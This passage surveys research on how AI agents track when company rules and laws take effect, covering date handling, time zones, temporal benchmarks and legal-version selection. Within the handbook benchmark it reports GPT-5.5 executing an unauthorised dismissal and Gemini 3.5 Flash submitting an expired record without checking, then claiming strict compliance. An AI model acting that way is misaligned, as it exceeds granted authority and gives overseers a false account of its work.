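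The best builder, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that scored 23.9% over 53 tasks, while agents built by an expert who already knew the correct rules scored 82.2%. In the largest banking tasks, builders opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. Keyword search is risky when rules change, because a builder that finds a clear decision in a March email has no obvious reason to look for the May email that reversed it.

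In some tasks, builders could learn some of the requirements only from a simulated client. Builders that never questioned the client averaged 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those that asked four or more questions averaged 0.50. Stronger builders may also ask more, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. In one case, a builder searched three times for a missing memo on a minimum funding amount, gave up and delivered the agent without the amount. The client would have supplied the figure, $2,500, if asked.

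Shi and colleagues don't score superseded decisions separately, and testing ends when the builder delivers the agent. The results therefore concern finding the decision now in force. Shi and colleagues leave upkeep after later policy changes to future work, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would switch rules on a set date.

### Amendments and expiry dates in handbooks

Even when a company gives its agent a finished handbook, the agent has to decide which later messages can change it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues at Surge AI, 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks involving files, email and chat, under handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. When Surge AI first presented the results, no model succeeded on more than 25% of the tasks. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 36.2%.

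In one task, the person who wrote a university's staff procedures amends them by email, and the user tells the agent to follow her email wherever the two conflict. An agent that follows the handbook instead schedules exit interviews at the wrong times. In another task, a vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee at once, but the handbook requires written authorisation from one of two other people. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined, including one in which it had looked for the authorisation and found none.

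Both emails are newer than the handbook, so an agent gets the second task wrong if it always follows the latest message, and the first wrong if it always follows the handbook. It has to check who has the authority to change the rule, just as it does when someone announces a future rule.

A pharmacy task comes closest to testing how agents handle dates. The handbook accepts laboratory results for six months and forbids staff to submit older ones to an insurer. The patient's result was dated 29 September 2025 and the task was set on 30 March 2026, one day too late. The file name contained the date, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request anyway, without opening the file. It then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Calculating dates more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the agent never looked at the date.

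Two of the 65 tasks include a superseded copy of the handbook, but Panavas and colleagues don't report agents' results on those two separately. Their examples involve amendments that already apply and documents that have expired. None requires an agent to wait until an adopted rule takes effect before applying it.

### Rules learned from corrections or training

An agent may also learn about a change from someone who corrects its mistakes. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies policies whose wording doesn't match what the company wants. For example, an airline's written policy offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight, but the airline means to compensate them even if they keep the flight.

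With PolicyBank, a tester points out the error and the agent stores a corrected condition for using the relevant tool. The agent then faces related cases, such as another customer with the same problem. On tasks with such gaps, earlier memory methods almost never succeeded, while PolicyBank closed up to 82% of the distance to a human-guided ideal.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to new regulations, but the gaps they test concern scope, exceptions and false conditions, not start dates. With dated rules, an agent could also apply a correction too early. Suppose a tester at the invented airline sees the agent offer $100 for a January flight and corrects the amount to $150. Unless the agent stores the departure date with the correction, it may start paying $150 for December flights too.

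Developers can also train a policy into the model so that they don't have to send the full text with every request. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, did this with generated policies and cut the length of the input by up to 97.3%. A model trained this way may keep following an old rule after the company changes it, so they also tested the trained models on overriding and substituting policies. Their method did better than a baseline trained only on worked examples.

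That result is relevant to late compliance, because an agent that can't override a rule it learned in training will keep following it after the change, but it provides little evidence about timing. Liu and colleagues give each policy an identifier, and in practice a separate system would choose the identifier for each request. If that system used today's date instead of the flight date, a model at the invented airline could follow every identifier and still pay the wrong amount.

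## Knowing the present date and comparing it with the effective date

An agent at the invented airline may have both compensation amounts in its notes, with the departure dates each applies to, and still pay the wrong amount because it has today's date wrong. The agent needs today's date if the customer writes "my flight last Monday", but not if the customer gives the date of the flight. It also needs today's date to tell whether a deadline has passed and whether a policy page it read earlier may have changed since.

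### Where a model gets the date

A language model computes its output from the input text and its weights, the numbers that developers set during training. This computation doesn't depend on when it runs, so a model given the same text in March and again in September can't distinguish the two occasions. The model does register the order of words, but without timestamps, that order doesn't show whether a reply came after ten seconds or ten days.

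The date therefore has to come from outside the model. Developers can write it into the system prompt or give the agent a tool that reads a computer's clock. The software around the agent can also timestamp every message. Without any of these, the model can only guess the date from its training data.

A model's guess at the present date is usually too early, because its training data ends months before its release and customers may use it for another year or more. A model that assumes it is still the year its data ended will treat every rule that has started since then as a future rule. For example, if an agent believes it is 2024 and reads that a fee changes "from 1 January 2026", it will keep charging the old fee after that date, which is late compliance.

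A correct date can become outdated during a conversation. If the software writes the date into the system prompt only once, a conversation that begins on the evening of 31 December will still show that date on 1 January. Message timestamps stay current only while messages keep arriving, and an agent may work for hours after the last one. A clock tool gives the right time when called, but the agent has to decide to call it, and the answer may be in the server's time zone rather than the customer's.

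When two sources disagree about the date, the agent should prefer the fresher one and the one that the company controls. A customer's message shouldn't override the company's clock, because a customer who wants January's rates can write that it is January. The clock can also be wrong, as when a computer that has lost its settings reports a date in 1970. If the clock's date is earlier than the agent's newest records, the agent should stop before it does anything it can't undo.

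An agent with no reliable date can often give an answer that is correct both before and after the rule changes, such as "$100 for flights before 1 January 2027 and $150 from then on."

### Gemini and the current year

In April 2025, a user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Google's model had misjudged the year. In its reasoning, the model had dismissed dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's machine. When the user questioned this, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

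That November, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Gemini 3 a day early and told it the year was 2025, but it rejected the date, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains. It accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date once it could look online.

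Even with web search, a model can be given the right date and not believe it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post, quotes summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning from February 2026, when the model could search the web. In one, the prompt gave the current time as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as further evidence that someone was testing it. It called the search results "almost certainly simulated". In another, it considered whether the system clock was wrong. The blogger adds, however, that its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

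These are individual reports about one company's models, so they can't establish how often the problem occurs or whether later models still have it. But they show that putting the date in the prompt may not be enough, because an agent that treats 2026 as fiction has no firm basis for deciding that a rule from January 2026 is in force.

Models can use a supplied date when nothing contradicts it. In *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models a timeline and a stated "current time", such as 1905, and asked them to rate each event's closeness to that time from 0 to 1. The ratings peaked at the stated present and fell on both sides, though some models' ratings became erratic for events more than 50 years away. Zhang and Rayz had replaced the names in the timelines with placeholders, so the timelines gave little sign that the stated date might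 be false. Gemini, by contrast, was given news that conflicted with its training data. A developer could therefore state alongside the date that it comes from the system clock and that the model should expect events later than its training data.

### Time that passes between messages

An agent that has the date must also allow for the time that has passed since it last checked something. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called TicToc, with 76 scenarios in which an agent looks something up or makes a change, such as a booking, and the user later asks a follow-up question. The agent can answer from the conversation or call its tool again.

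The researchers wrote sample conversations, had GPT-4o generate more, and kept 1,864 after checks by another model and by people. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in the gap before the user's last message. The typical gap depends on how quickly the subject changes.

| Subject | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change, such as airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
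| Changes now and then, such as hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast-changing, such as share prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each version, choosing between answering directly and calling the tool, and they could mark their preference as slight. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the average judgment was clearly on one side, so the test leaves out the cases that people found doubtful.

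Let $r_{\text{tool}}$ be the share of cases in which a model called the tool when people wanted it to, and $r_{\text{direct}}$ the share in which it answered directly when people wanted that. The score is the average of the two:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{tool}} + r_{\text{direct}}).$$

A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on one part and 0% on the other, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

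Timestamps led most models to call tools more often, even when people preferred a direct answer. Models also called tools more in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, so they may have been using the number of messages as a rough sign of how old the information was. Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning, mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", raised scores by at most about 4 points, so the difficulty wasn't subtracting one time from another. A general reminder that time passes had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models.

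Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained small open models, of up to 8 billion parameters, to favour the choices people preferred. They trained on 50 of the scenarios and tested on the other 26, and every model improved greatly. The test subjects were new, so the models hadn't merely memorised which subjects to look up again.

TicToc is useful evidence about stale policy pages, since its slow-changing scenarios include company policies and tax brackets. However, elapsed time is a poor guide when a rule changes on a set date. Suppose an agent reads a fee on a page at 23:58 on 31 December, and the customer asks about it at 00:03. Most people would probably answer from memory after only five minutes, but the fee may have changed at midnight. An agent that has stored the date of the next change can check the page again once that date arrives, whether the gap is five minutes or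 three months. None of the TicToc scores measures whether an agent does this, and all 18 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Elapsed time as a direct input

The system may leave a timestamp out of the text, a user may contradict it, or it may get lost in a long conversation. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to supply elapsed time to a model without using text.

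In one experiment, researchers kept the original weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fixed and added a few trainable ones, about 0.3% of the total. Their software converted the seconds since an event, such as the start of a job, into 31 numbers. The added weights used these numbers to scale and shift the model's internal values while it processed the prompt.

The prompt describes a situation, for example stored data that stays valid for one hour, and the model picks one of four actions, such as reusing the data or fetching it again. The right choice depends on both the prompt and the hidden time.

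| How the model received the time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In the text, after training with text timestamps | 99% |
| Through the hidden input | 93% |
| Hidden input set to zero | 55% |
| Hidden input taken from a different case | 33% |
| In the text, with no training for the task | 37% |

The hidden input clearly affected the model's choices, but a plain text timestamp worked better once Siavoshian and colleagues had trained the model to use it. Without that training, the model scored 37% whether or not it had a timestamp. In TicToc, small models also learned to use timestamps only through training.

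When the hidden time was wrong, the model chose the action that fitted the false time in about nine out of ten cases where that action was available. It also followed the hidden time in 91% of cases where the text gave a different time. Siavoshian and colleagues warn that a real system should detect such conflicts instead of silently following one source.

The model did poorly on questions about usage quotas alone, scoring 51%. In training, it had seen quotas only in combination with other limits. It often chose to wait when the quota had already reset, an error that resembles late compliance. For simple deadlines, Siavoshian and colleagues recommend using ordinary code.

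### Turning words into dates

Before an agent can compare two dates, it often has to work them out from phrases such as "next week". *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that answer questions about time, points out that such a phrase has to be interpreted relative to the document's publication date, not the day someone reads it.

Suppose a manager writes on Wednesday 2 December 2026 that a rule starts "next Friday". Some readers will take this to mean 4 December and others 11 December. An agent that opens the message on Monday 7 December and counts from that day may arrive at 18 December. If the agent knows when the manager wrote the message, it can rule out the 18th but still can't tell which of the other two dates the manager meant, so it should ask.

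"Within 30 days" raises different questions. If a customer buys a coat on 1 December and the day of purchase doesn't count, the last day for a return is 31 December. If it does count, the last day is 30 December. For a purchase on day $d$, the last day is

$$d + 30 \quad\text{or}\quad d + 29.$$

The period might also run from delivery instead of purchase, which could move the limit by a week. Also, 30 days is not the same as a month. Thirty days after 31 January 2027 is 2 March, but one month after it would be 31 February, which doesn't exist, so many programs return 28 February.

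Small words also decide what happens on the start date itself.

| Wording | 31 December | 1 January | 2 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule applies from 1 January | Old | New | New |
| New rule applies after 1 January | Old | Old | New |
| Old rule applies until 1 January | Old | Unclear | New |

ChronoState uses the first of these conventions. Stored data is valid while the elapsed time is below the limit, and the model has to refresh it once the time reaches the limit. The inequality $s \le t(x) < e$ follows the same convention, so a rule is in force on its start date but not on its end date.

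A common software error ends the old rule 24 hours early. A company records that the rule ends on "31 December", meaning the end of that day, but a program reads the date as midnight at its start, so no rule covers 31 December. "Midnight on 31 December" is just as risky in a notice, because it can mean the start or the end of the day.

To count business days, an agent needs a list of holidays for the right place. Suppose a rule starts on the fifth business day after a notice that the company sends on Wednesday 23 December 2026. If the agent skips only weekends, it gets 30 December. With US bank holidays it gets 31 December, because Christmas Day falls on a Friday. In England, Monday 28 December is also a holiday because Boxing Day falls on a Saturday. The count then continues past New Year's Day, another holiday, and ends on Monday 4 January. An agent that uses the US list for an English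 customer would apply the rule four days early.

Dates set by other calendars need another conversion. A shop might set longer opening hours from the first day of Ramadan, which falls on a different Gregorian date each year. In some countries, the start also depends on a sighting of the moon, so the agent can't calculate the exact date and has to wait until the evening before to be certain of it.

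### A rule that starts at midnight in New York

A fictional subscription company in New York raises its cancellation fee from $20 to $30. The new fee applies to requests the company receives from 00:00 on 1 January 2027, New York time. New York is five hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in January, so the rule takes effect at 05:00 UTC. Three customers ask to cancel.

| Customer | Customer's local time | UTC | New York time | Correct fee |
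|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 1 January, 09:00 | 1 January, 00:00 | 31 December, 19:00 | $20 |
| London | 1 January, 04:30 | 1 January, 04:30 | 31 December, 23:30 | $20 |
| Los Angeles | 31 December, 22:00 | 1 January, 06:00 | 1 January, 01:00 | $30 |

An agent that takes the date from a server set to UTC gets 1 January for all three requests and charges everyone $30, which is premature compliance for the customers in Tokyo and London. An agent that uses each customer's own date gets all three charges wrong. It makes the same mistake for Tokyo and London, and it charges the customer in Los Angeles $20, which is late compliance.

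To get the right answer, the agent has to convert both the start of the rule and the time of the request to UTC, then compare them as moments:

$$\text{new fee applies if } t_{\text{request}} \ge \text{1 January 2027, 05:00 UTC}.$$

An agent should look up New York's UTC offset for the date the rule starts, not the day it reads the notice. For example, if a rule starts at midnight New York time on 1 July, the city is on summer time, four hours behind UTC, so the rule starts at 04:00 UTC.

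If the company had written "midnight in your local time", all three fees would change. The customers in Tokyo and London would pay $30 and the one in Los Angeles $20. If the notice didn't mention a time zone, the company's own zone would be a sensible first guess, but the agent should confirm it before charging anyone close to the boundary.

### What temporal reasoning benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for reasoning about time usually put the relevant facts in the question or assume that the model knows them. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a common division between calculating with dates and understanding how events relate in time. TRAM (Wang and Zhao, 2024) has 38 tasks on topics such as order, duration and frequency, and half of the tasks involve mathematics. Test of Time (Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has one part on calculation,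 including schedules and time zones, and another on the order of events.

Newer tests make models combine several steps. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026) presents 600 generated puzzles in which a model has to find every date that satisfies a list of clues. For example, a puzzle might ask for the second Tuesday of a 30-day month in the year the Berlin Wall fell. A model would have to give four dates, one each in April, June, September and November 1989.

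Wang and Dong tested 13 models from 2025. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the puzzles and no other model reached 37%. When the researchers replaced each historical clue with the dates it referred to, GPT-5 solved 84.7%. Web search helped on the original puzzles, but models using it nearly always scored lower than they did when given the dates. A tool for running code lowered GPT-5's score on the original puzzles. One of the researchers, using a web browser, solved about 80% of a sample of 30 puzzles.

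Most of GPT-5's errors on the original puzzles seem to come from identifying the dates, not from combining them. A company rule that starts "30 days after the merger closes" presents the same problem, because the agent has to find the closing date before it can add 30 days.

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) asked six models 37,380 questions about converting dates between the Gregorian calendar and five others, including the Islamic, Hebrew and Chinese lunar calendars. One type of question asked what the Islamic date will be ten days after a given Gregorian date. The questions assumed current dates from 1960 to 2060. Average accuracy was 34.5%, and it dropped sharply for future dates. The average may overstate the models' ability, because "yes" was the right answer to every yes-or-no question.

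Miao and colleagues then had GPT-4o write short programs that called a calendar conversion tool. Accuracy rose to 95.31%, compared with 59.29% for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The result shows that a model from 2024 could turn a question about dates into working code far more reliably than it could do the conversion itself. It doesn't test whether the tool is right, because the same tool produced the answer key. Most of the remaining errors came from programs that failed to run or contained small logical mistakes.

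A high score may also reflect practice with a particular test. Abbood and colleagues trained six models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on the calculation or event-order part of TRAM or Test of Time. Accuracy rose by an average of 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on the part used for training, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on the matching part of the other benchmark. If the models had learned to calculate with dates in general, training on one benchmark's date calculations should have improved accuracy on the other's.

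In one apparent exception, training on TRAM's calculation tasks raised scores on its event-order tasks by 11.1 points, but the researchers read the answers and found that most of the gain came from formatting. Both kinds of task require a letter as the answer, and the trained models had learned to give it in a form the scoring program could read.

Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how much each question relied on each of 18 abilities. Training on these questions improved performance most on those that required everyday or social knowledge, and less on those that required calculation or logic. Separately, they trained models on hard logic and mathematics questions unrelated to time. These models improved at logic and calculation, but their accuracy on questions about time didn't change.

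The main objection to these results is that the models were small. An exploratory run with a 32-billion-parameter model gave small and mixed effects, including a 3.7-point gain on Test of Time's calculations after practice on TRAM's. The much larger models that companies use in agents may well have more general skills. Still, a company can't assume that a model with a high TRAM score will handle the company's notice periods correctly.

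Formatting also affects tests of newer models. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6-Luna, on 360 stories, asking for the time relation between every pair of events. All five scored below the 60.7% accuracy of a program that always answered "before", mostly because the scoring program discarded rows in the answer tables that had a symbol too many or too few. Among the answers the scoring program could read, the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got 75% right. The models did worst on flashbacks, where the later event comes first in the text. An email thread that quotes an old decision below a new one has the same structure.

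### From a benchmark score to an effective date

A low score on date calculation is a good reason to have a model use code for such calculations, but a high score is weaker evidence that an agent will apply a rule at the right time. Benchmark questions usually give the current date, the relevant event and whether the limits are inclusive. An agent has to work these out from messages and documents before it can calculate anything.

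Some invented figures show how little the calculation may contribute. Suppose an agent identifies the right reference event in 90% of cases, gives it the right date and time zone in 95%, finds the right start date in 90% and compares the two correctly in 99%. If the errors are independent, the agent gets the whole case right in

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.99 \approx 76\%$$

of cases. Perfect arithmetic would raise this only to 77%, whereas always finding the right start date would raise it to 85%.

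Legal benchmarks that test whether a model can identify the version of a statute governing a case cover more of these steps. In a timed negotiation, the agent must also account for the current time changing as it works. A company could quickly check its own agent by testing the same request just before and just after a rule takes effect, then repeating both tests with the customer in another time zone. Passing all four cases would be better evidence of how the agent will handle that rule than a high score on TRAM.

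## Choosing the version of a law that governs a case

An agent that knows today's date and has the full text of a law can still apply the wrong version, because the right version usually depends on when an event in the case happened. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a test question about a German driver whom the police stopped on 3 March 2017. He smelled of alcohol, and an officer ordered a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the police then needed a judge's approval unless waiting would endanger the evidence. Since 24 August 2017 they have been able to order the sample themselves in drink-driving cases, so an agent that reads only today's code will wrongly call the order lawful.

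Many legal systems start from the principle of non-retroactivity, under which a new law doesn't govern events before it took effect. Otherwise, people couldn't know which rules would later decide whether they had acted lawfully. For example, a Chinese court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 normally applies the law in force in 2016, although the Civil Code replaced that law on 1 January 2021.

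A new law sometimes governs events that happened before it took effect. Under the Chinese Supreme People's Court's rules for the transition, the Civil Code can govern earlier events if it better protects the parties' rights, or if the old law had no rule on the matter. In criminal law, a milder new statute often covers earlier acts. Lawyers call this exception *lex mitior*, and *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) lists it among the reasons to record a rule's applicability separately from its entry into the legal order.

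Some cases involve events both before and after a change in the law. Suppose a Chinese company signed a supply contract in 2019 and delivered faulty goods in 2020 and 2022. The old Contract Law governs the dispute about the first delivery, and the Civil Code governs the dispute about the second. The date of each delivery determines which law applies, not the date of signing, so an agent that relies on a single date will get one of the two disputes wrong.

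### How often the current text is the wrong one

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 decisions of Thai courts with the statutes as they stood on 1 September 2026. About half of the decisions, and 67% of those from the Supreme Court, cited law that had since changed or disappeared.

In one case, a woman died leaving no husband, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the 1999 version of the law didn't include siblings among the heirs. A 2015 version added them. A model awarded the sister the money when it read the current version, but rejected her claim, as the court had, when it read the 1999 version.

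To measure how much the version matters, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models different versions of the right section of the law. Answers earned up to ten points under the Thai bar examiners' rubric. Models lost 0.25 points on average when given the current text of an amended section, and 0.79 when the section no longer existed. The 0.25-point loss came entirely from the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, on which models lost 0.45 points. They lost nothing on the 331 where it had changed only the wording. An agent therefore gains little from tracking versions that differ only in wording, but it has to compare versions to find out which ones those are.

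Akarajaradwong and colleagues also checked 53 legal benchmarks. Two of these, LexKairos and TALD-Bench, grade a model on which version of the law it uses, although the researchers say that none does. Only nine of the 53 fully record which version the correct answer relies on, so a model can score well on most legal tests without choosing between versions.

### Old and new law in Chinese judgments

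Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, built TALD-Bench from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. The courts applied the Civil Code in half of these cases and one of the statutes it replaced, such as the Contract Law or the Property Law, in the other half.

A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply. The provisions that the court cited serve as the correct answer. Let $y_i$ be the version of provision $i$ that the court applied and $\hat{y}_i$ the version that the model chose, with $-1$ meaning that the provision doesn't apply. The score for a case is

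$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } \hat{y}_i = y_i \neq -1}{\text{number of } i \text{ with } y_i \neq -1 \text{ or } \hat{y}_i \neq -1}.$$

Suppose the court applied one provision of the old Contract Law and one of the old Property Law. A model that names the first correctly, gives the Civil Code version of the second and adds an irrelevant third provision scores one out of three.

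Running every model on every case would have cost too much, so the researchers drew 100 random cases from each half and repeated this four times. They tested nine models with reasoning switched on, so each model wrote out intermediate steps before answering. The last column of the table shows the results when they added a reminder about timing.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
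|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 23.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0% | 14.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 13.5% | 47.4% |
| LegalOne-8B | 80.0% | 9.3% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 9.2% | 39.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.7% | 8.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8% | 2.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 2.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 1.4% | 11.3% |

Every model scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Civil Code where the court had applied an earlier statute, and at most 14% came from the reverse. In the remaining errors, the model missed the relevant law altogether.

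Ignorance of the law explains little of this. When Huang and colleagues asked the models which of two statutes each of 50 provisions came from, the models got 88% to 100% right. Another 16 questions stated when something had happened and asked whether the old or the new law applied. All nine models scored above 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Both sets of questions made the choice between old and new law explicit, but in the court cases the model had to notice it for itself.

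### Why a reminder helped more than extra reasoning

The reminder was to consider when events had happened, when laws were in effect and whether they were retroactive. It included no rule for choosing between old and new law, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from 13.5% to 47.4%. A longer reminder that summarised non-retroactivity and its exceptions raised Qwen3-80B's score further, to 51.2%, but did not further improve Qwen3-235B's.

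The reminder worked mainly with reasoning switched on. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose only from 1.3% to 2.8%. Qwen3-30B without reasoning had the highest old-law score of all before the reminder, 29.2%, but fell to 26.4% with the short version and 16.4% with the long one.

Without a reminder, more reasoning seldom helped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1.4% and 2.6% from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 13.1% and 14.6%. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-30B's score from 29.2% to 2.0%. The clearest exception was GPT-5.4, whose score rose from 2.1% to 23.7%.

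Huang and colleagues suspect that models settle too quickly on the law they know best. If a model has already assumed that the Civil Code applies, it uses further reasoning to apply the Code carefully. In support, they found that models' scores on old-law cases barely correlated with their scores on three general tests of science, academic knowledge and programming (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.19). With the short reminder, the correlations rose to between 0.47 and 0.70, perhaps because it led the stronger models to reason about which law applied. These correlations are rough because they rest on only 10 to 13 model settings.

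The researchers also measured how undecided four open models were at the points where their reasoning mentioned legal versions. If a model gives probability $p(v)$ to each possible next word $v$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. With the longer reminder, Qwen3-30B's average entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.46 while its accuracy rose from 2% to 45%. That fits the idea that the reminder reopened a question the model had treated as settled. But a model can be less certain of its next word without having weighed two statutes against each other, and Qwen3-235B's entropy rose between the short and the long reminder with no gain in accuracy.

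Huang and colleagues tested the reminders only on old-law cases, which is a serious gap in the experiment. A reminder that made a model favour old law in every case would look just as good on those cases but would worsen its answers on new-law cases.

The next table gives their results for newer models, which had no reminder. The last column is the simple average of the other two.

| Model and reasoning effort | Old-law cases | New-law cases | Average |
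|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 12.4% | 78.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 41.0% | 68.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 2.9% | 80.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 36.0% | 61.4% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 31.4% | 70.3% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 32.3% | 71.7% | 52.0% |

Newer models do much better on old-law cases, though all of them still do worse on these than on new-law cases. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 33 points on old-law cases but lost 19 on new-law cases, so part of its improvement came from applying old law more often in general, not from better judging which cases need it. More reasoning effort didn't always help, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell back to 32.9% on old-law cases at its maximum setting.

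### Remembering which version was in force

In LexKairos, Li and colleagues put the date in the question, so the model doesn't have to find the reference event. The model must answer from memory, without documents. In 480 questions, it says whether a given version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given day. GPT-5.4 got 66.88% of these right without reasoning and 90.83% with it. In another 452 questions, the model has to name the version in force. Reasoning made no real difference to GPT-5.4 on these questions, with 59.96% right without it and 58.63% with it, and none of the eight models exceeded 61%.

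A third set of questions helps explain the contrast. GPT-5.4 could give a statute's exact start date 79% of the time even without reasoning. So in many of the yes-or-no questions, it probably knew the date but failed to compare it with the day in the question, and reasoning fixes that. But naming a version requires recalling a label such as "2009 Amendment", which reasoning can't supply if the model doesn't remember it.

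The errors fit this explanation. In 85% of them, on average, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong label or left it out. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out the label less often but invented one more often. The figure of about 60% is a reason to give agents the list of amendments. It doesn't predict how well an agent that can look up the list would perform, because that agent doesn't need to remember the amendments.

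*norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a similar task. The questions asked for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on stated dates, again without documents. The model got 46.7% of 880 questions right. In 6.5% of cases it gave a value from an earlier version of the provision. Most of its other errors were numbers that didn't appear in the provision's recorded history.

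Nicolaysen counted 57 times when the model gave an earlier value and 49 when it gave a later one. These counts don't show the strong lean towards newer law found in TALD-Bench. The tasks differ in several ways, and some Norwegian provisions have no later version to confuse them with. Still, the two results differ as one would expect if the lean arises mostly when the model isn't told which date matters.

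### Filtering German statutes by date

Prior and colleagues tested for errors in both directions with 312 questions on six German statutes. A Gemini model wrote the questions from pairs of old and new versions, and legal experts accepted fewer than half of its 697 drafts. Another Gemini model graded the answers. An expert regraded 192 of them, and the expert's grades closely matched the model's.

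For 115 questions, the law had changed after the tested models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects in February 2025, by email, to a notice of termination. An email has been enough since 1 January 2025; before then, the objection had to be in writing. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so 40% is no better than guessing, and neither model earned full marks for its legal reasoning on any question. These errors are late compliance, and most came without warning, since ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer.

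Another 113 questions, including the one about the blood sample, needed an older version of one provision. For these, Prior and colleagues tried an as-of filter, a program that finds the date in the question and discards every version not in force on that day. The model then picks the relevant provisions from the statute's table of contents and answers from their text. The table gives the share of correct outcomes.

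| Model | No documents | Web search | As-of filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.40% | 63.72% | 81.42% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.56% | 46.90% | 72.57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.17% | 39.82% | 44.25% |

The jump for Claude Opus 4.5 overstates the filter's contribution. The model with the filter also had the text of the statute, which would have helped even if the law had never changed. The researchers had also told the models to decline when they weren't given enough information. Without documents, Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions and answered 40 of the other 88 correctly (45%). Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of their questions and saw accuracy drop substantially, but they don't report by how much.

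A French study, *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026), isolates the choice of version better. The researchers asked eleven models 209 questions about past tax law. The models averaged 2.7% correct when they could search only the current text, and 98.3% when the search covered every dated version and used the date in the question. The first figure is low almost by design, because the researchers kept only questions that models couldn't answer from memory, and the current text lacked the answer to all but one of them. The second is more informative because it shows that models can apply an old version almost perfectly once they have it.

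A filter needs start and end dates for each version of a law, and someone has to record them. For *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), a study of a Chinese legal search agent, law students recorded these dates for provisions across 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025.

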